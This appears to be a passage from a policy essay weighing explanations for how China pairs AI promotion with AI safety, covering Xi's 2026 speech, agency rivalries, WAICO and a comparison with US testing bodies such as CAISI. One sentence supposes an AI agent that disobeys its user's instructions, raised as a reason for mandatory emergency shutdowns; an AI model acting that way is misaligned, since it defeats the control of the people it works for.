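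A July 2026 speech by Xi contains all three apparent inconsistencies. In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he first recommends innovation and the use of AI in every industry, then calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Describing China's own policy, he compares AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He wants countries to align their rules and technical standards but also to protect the uniqueness of their cultures. He recognises the "important role" of the UN and celebrates the founding of WAICO.

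Xi's speechwriters may have collected a paragraph from each agency. If they did, bargaining between agencies could explain why the text includes everything, and the pairing of aims would not prove that Xi chose it. This is a serious problem for the test because outsiders cannot see the drafts.

The history of the pairing weakens the objection. Xi linked security and development in 2015, well before the CAC began to regulate recommendation algorithms. In 2018 he told the Politburo that China should study and prevent the potential risks of AI and keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". Li Keqiang, then premier, said the same year that the government did not want to impose "a regulatory straitjacket" on new industries straight away. Agencies may have supplied the clauses of later texts, but they worked from a combination that the top leaders had already approved.

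Officials cannot tell from the phrase "equal emphasis" what to do when a safety test would delay a product. Sheehan and Singer judge that China currently gives development more weight than risk, in both words and actions. Cory finds the opposite priority in data policy. He writes that the CAC and the National Data Administration push policy in opposite directions, and he expects the party's security interests to win whenever the two conflict.

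Both judgements could be right, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. The party may put political control ahead of growth, and growth ahead of precautions against rarer technical dangers. An official could then honestly claim to give *anquan* equal weight while being much stricter with a chatbot that criticises the party than with one that might help a hacker.

### Audience and strategic advantage

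Tailoring the message to the audience can explain both Ma's two speeches and why the foreign version of AI+ leaves out the policing that the State Council recommends at home. But Chinese officials also warn domestic audiences about AI risks. TC260 is turning some of the Framework's advice on human control into a compulsory standard for companies, and Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese readers, although it came with a translation. An English version is therefore weak evidence that TC260 wrote the first Framework for foreigners.

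Xi's speech somewhat supports the strategic explanation. In his recommendation on risk, he goes straight from keeping AI under human control to opposing governments that overstretch "the national security concept" and place their own security above that of others. He does not name the United States, but the American government justifies its chip restrictions on national security grounds. TC260 has likewise listed foreign export controls among the risks of AI. Chinese officials can present a trade dispute as a shared danger by including it in a discussion of safety.

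So far this language has also required China to give up little abroad, since no published agreement obliges it to hold back an AI model. The initiatives impose no strict rules, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek note, but they help China claim the moral high ground.

The strategic explanation is weaker for measures that cost Chinese companies money and win China no votes at the UN. If TC260 requires agents to have an emergency shutdown, developers will have to build and test it even if no foreign government notices. The motive might be party control, since an agent that doesn't follow its user's instructions might also break censorship rules, but that would be a domestic reason.

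WAICO could provide a better test of the strategic explanation. Basu expects China to use it to build agreement among its members, who would then coordinate their positions at the UN. The explanation will look weaker if the members call for strict tests that Chinese developers would also have to pass, and stronger if they mostly praise sovereignty and criticize export controls.

### Emphasis, sequence and follow-through

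The July 2026 proposals suggest that agencies influence a document's emphasis. Agencies may also influence which aims become rules first. The CAC already policed online content, so it started with content rules and later regulated deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions. For rules on weapons or self-improving models, it would need help from testing institutes and security agencies it does not control.

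The adoption drive had an easier start. The State Council approved its AI+ plan on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later, according to the translators' notes to the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The plan put the planning commission in charge of coordination, but no published order of the same rank seems to make one agency responsible for preparing for a loss of control of AI. The sequence might also reflect the leaders' preference for setting content rules and adoption targets first, whichever agency was best placed to act.

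Divided authority can also help explain why some safety proposals have achieved little. China's 2025 Action Plan encouraged countries to build platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments, but named no Chinese agency to start one. A year later, Guterres was still calling for countries to recognise one another's testing standards. Within China, several of CnAISDA's members can test models, but none seems to have the power to demand an unreleased one.

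The delay of the AI law is a less convincing example of obstruction by agencies. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 proposed sending a draft law to the legislature, but the State Council had not done so by April 2025, when Qiao-Franco and van Beek wrote. They explain that more pressing economic problems had taken priority over the law. If so, the government's priorities explain the delay without any ministry having to block the law.

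China can act quickly when senior leaders want something. WAICO went from Li's proposal to a signed treaty in less than a year, even though several agencies were involved. Fragmented authority therefore seems to do the most harm to projects without a senior sponsor. If compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities still lag far behind the push to adopt AI, the agencies may be partly responsible, but so will senior leaders for not using their power to settle the matter.

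### A comparison with the United States

The American government also promotes AI while worrying about its risks. In Basu's summary, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the United States wanted to win the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. In June 2026 the same administration created a voluntary system under which developers can submit advanced models for secret testing up to 30 days before release. Combining these aims is therefore not unique to China's bureaucracy.

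American agencies have competed over who should carry out this policy. According to Asia Society, the Office of the National Cyber Director made a "major power play" to lead on advanced models, though its experience is mainly in defending networks. The National Security Agency wants a large part in testing them, and the White House science office has concentrated on promotion. The Commerce Department houses the main testing centre, CAISI, but the department's officials also used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

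In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government set up a new testing system. Such disputes can determine who tests a model and whether the public sees the results, but they do not explain why the US government wants both powerful AI and protection from it.

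A change of president had a broader effect. Joe Biden's administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute and sponsored a UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Under Trump, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and officials talked more about American dominance. Many of the same agencies remained, which suggests that leaders influence the balance between a government's aims more than agencies do. Xi has led China since 2012, so there has been no similar change to test how far China's position depends on him.

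The American case also shows how much official documents can leave out. Outsiders know about Burns's removal and the order to stop publishing because the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal reported them. The published executive order alone suggests much less conflict. Chinese newspapers do not report quarrels between central agencies like this, so the lack of such stories is poor evidence that the agencies agree.
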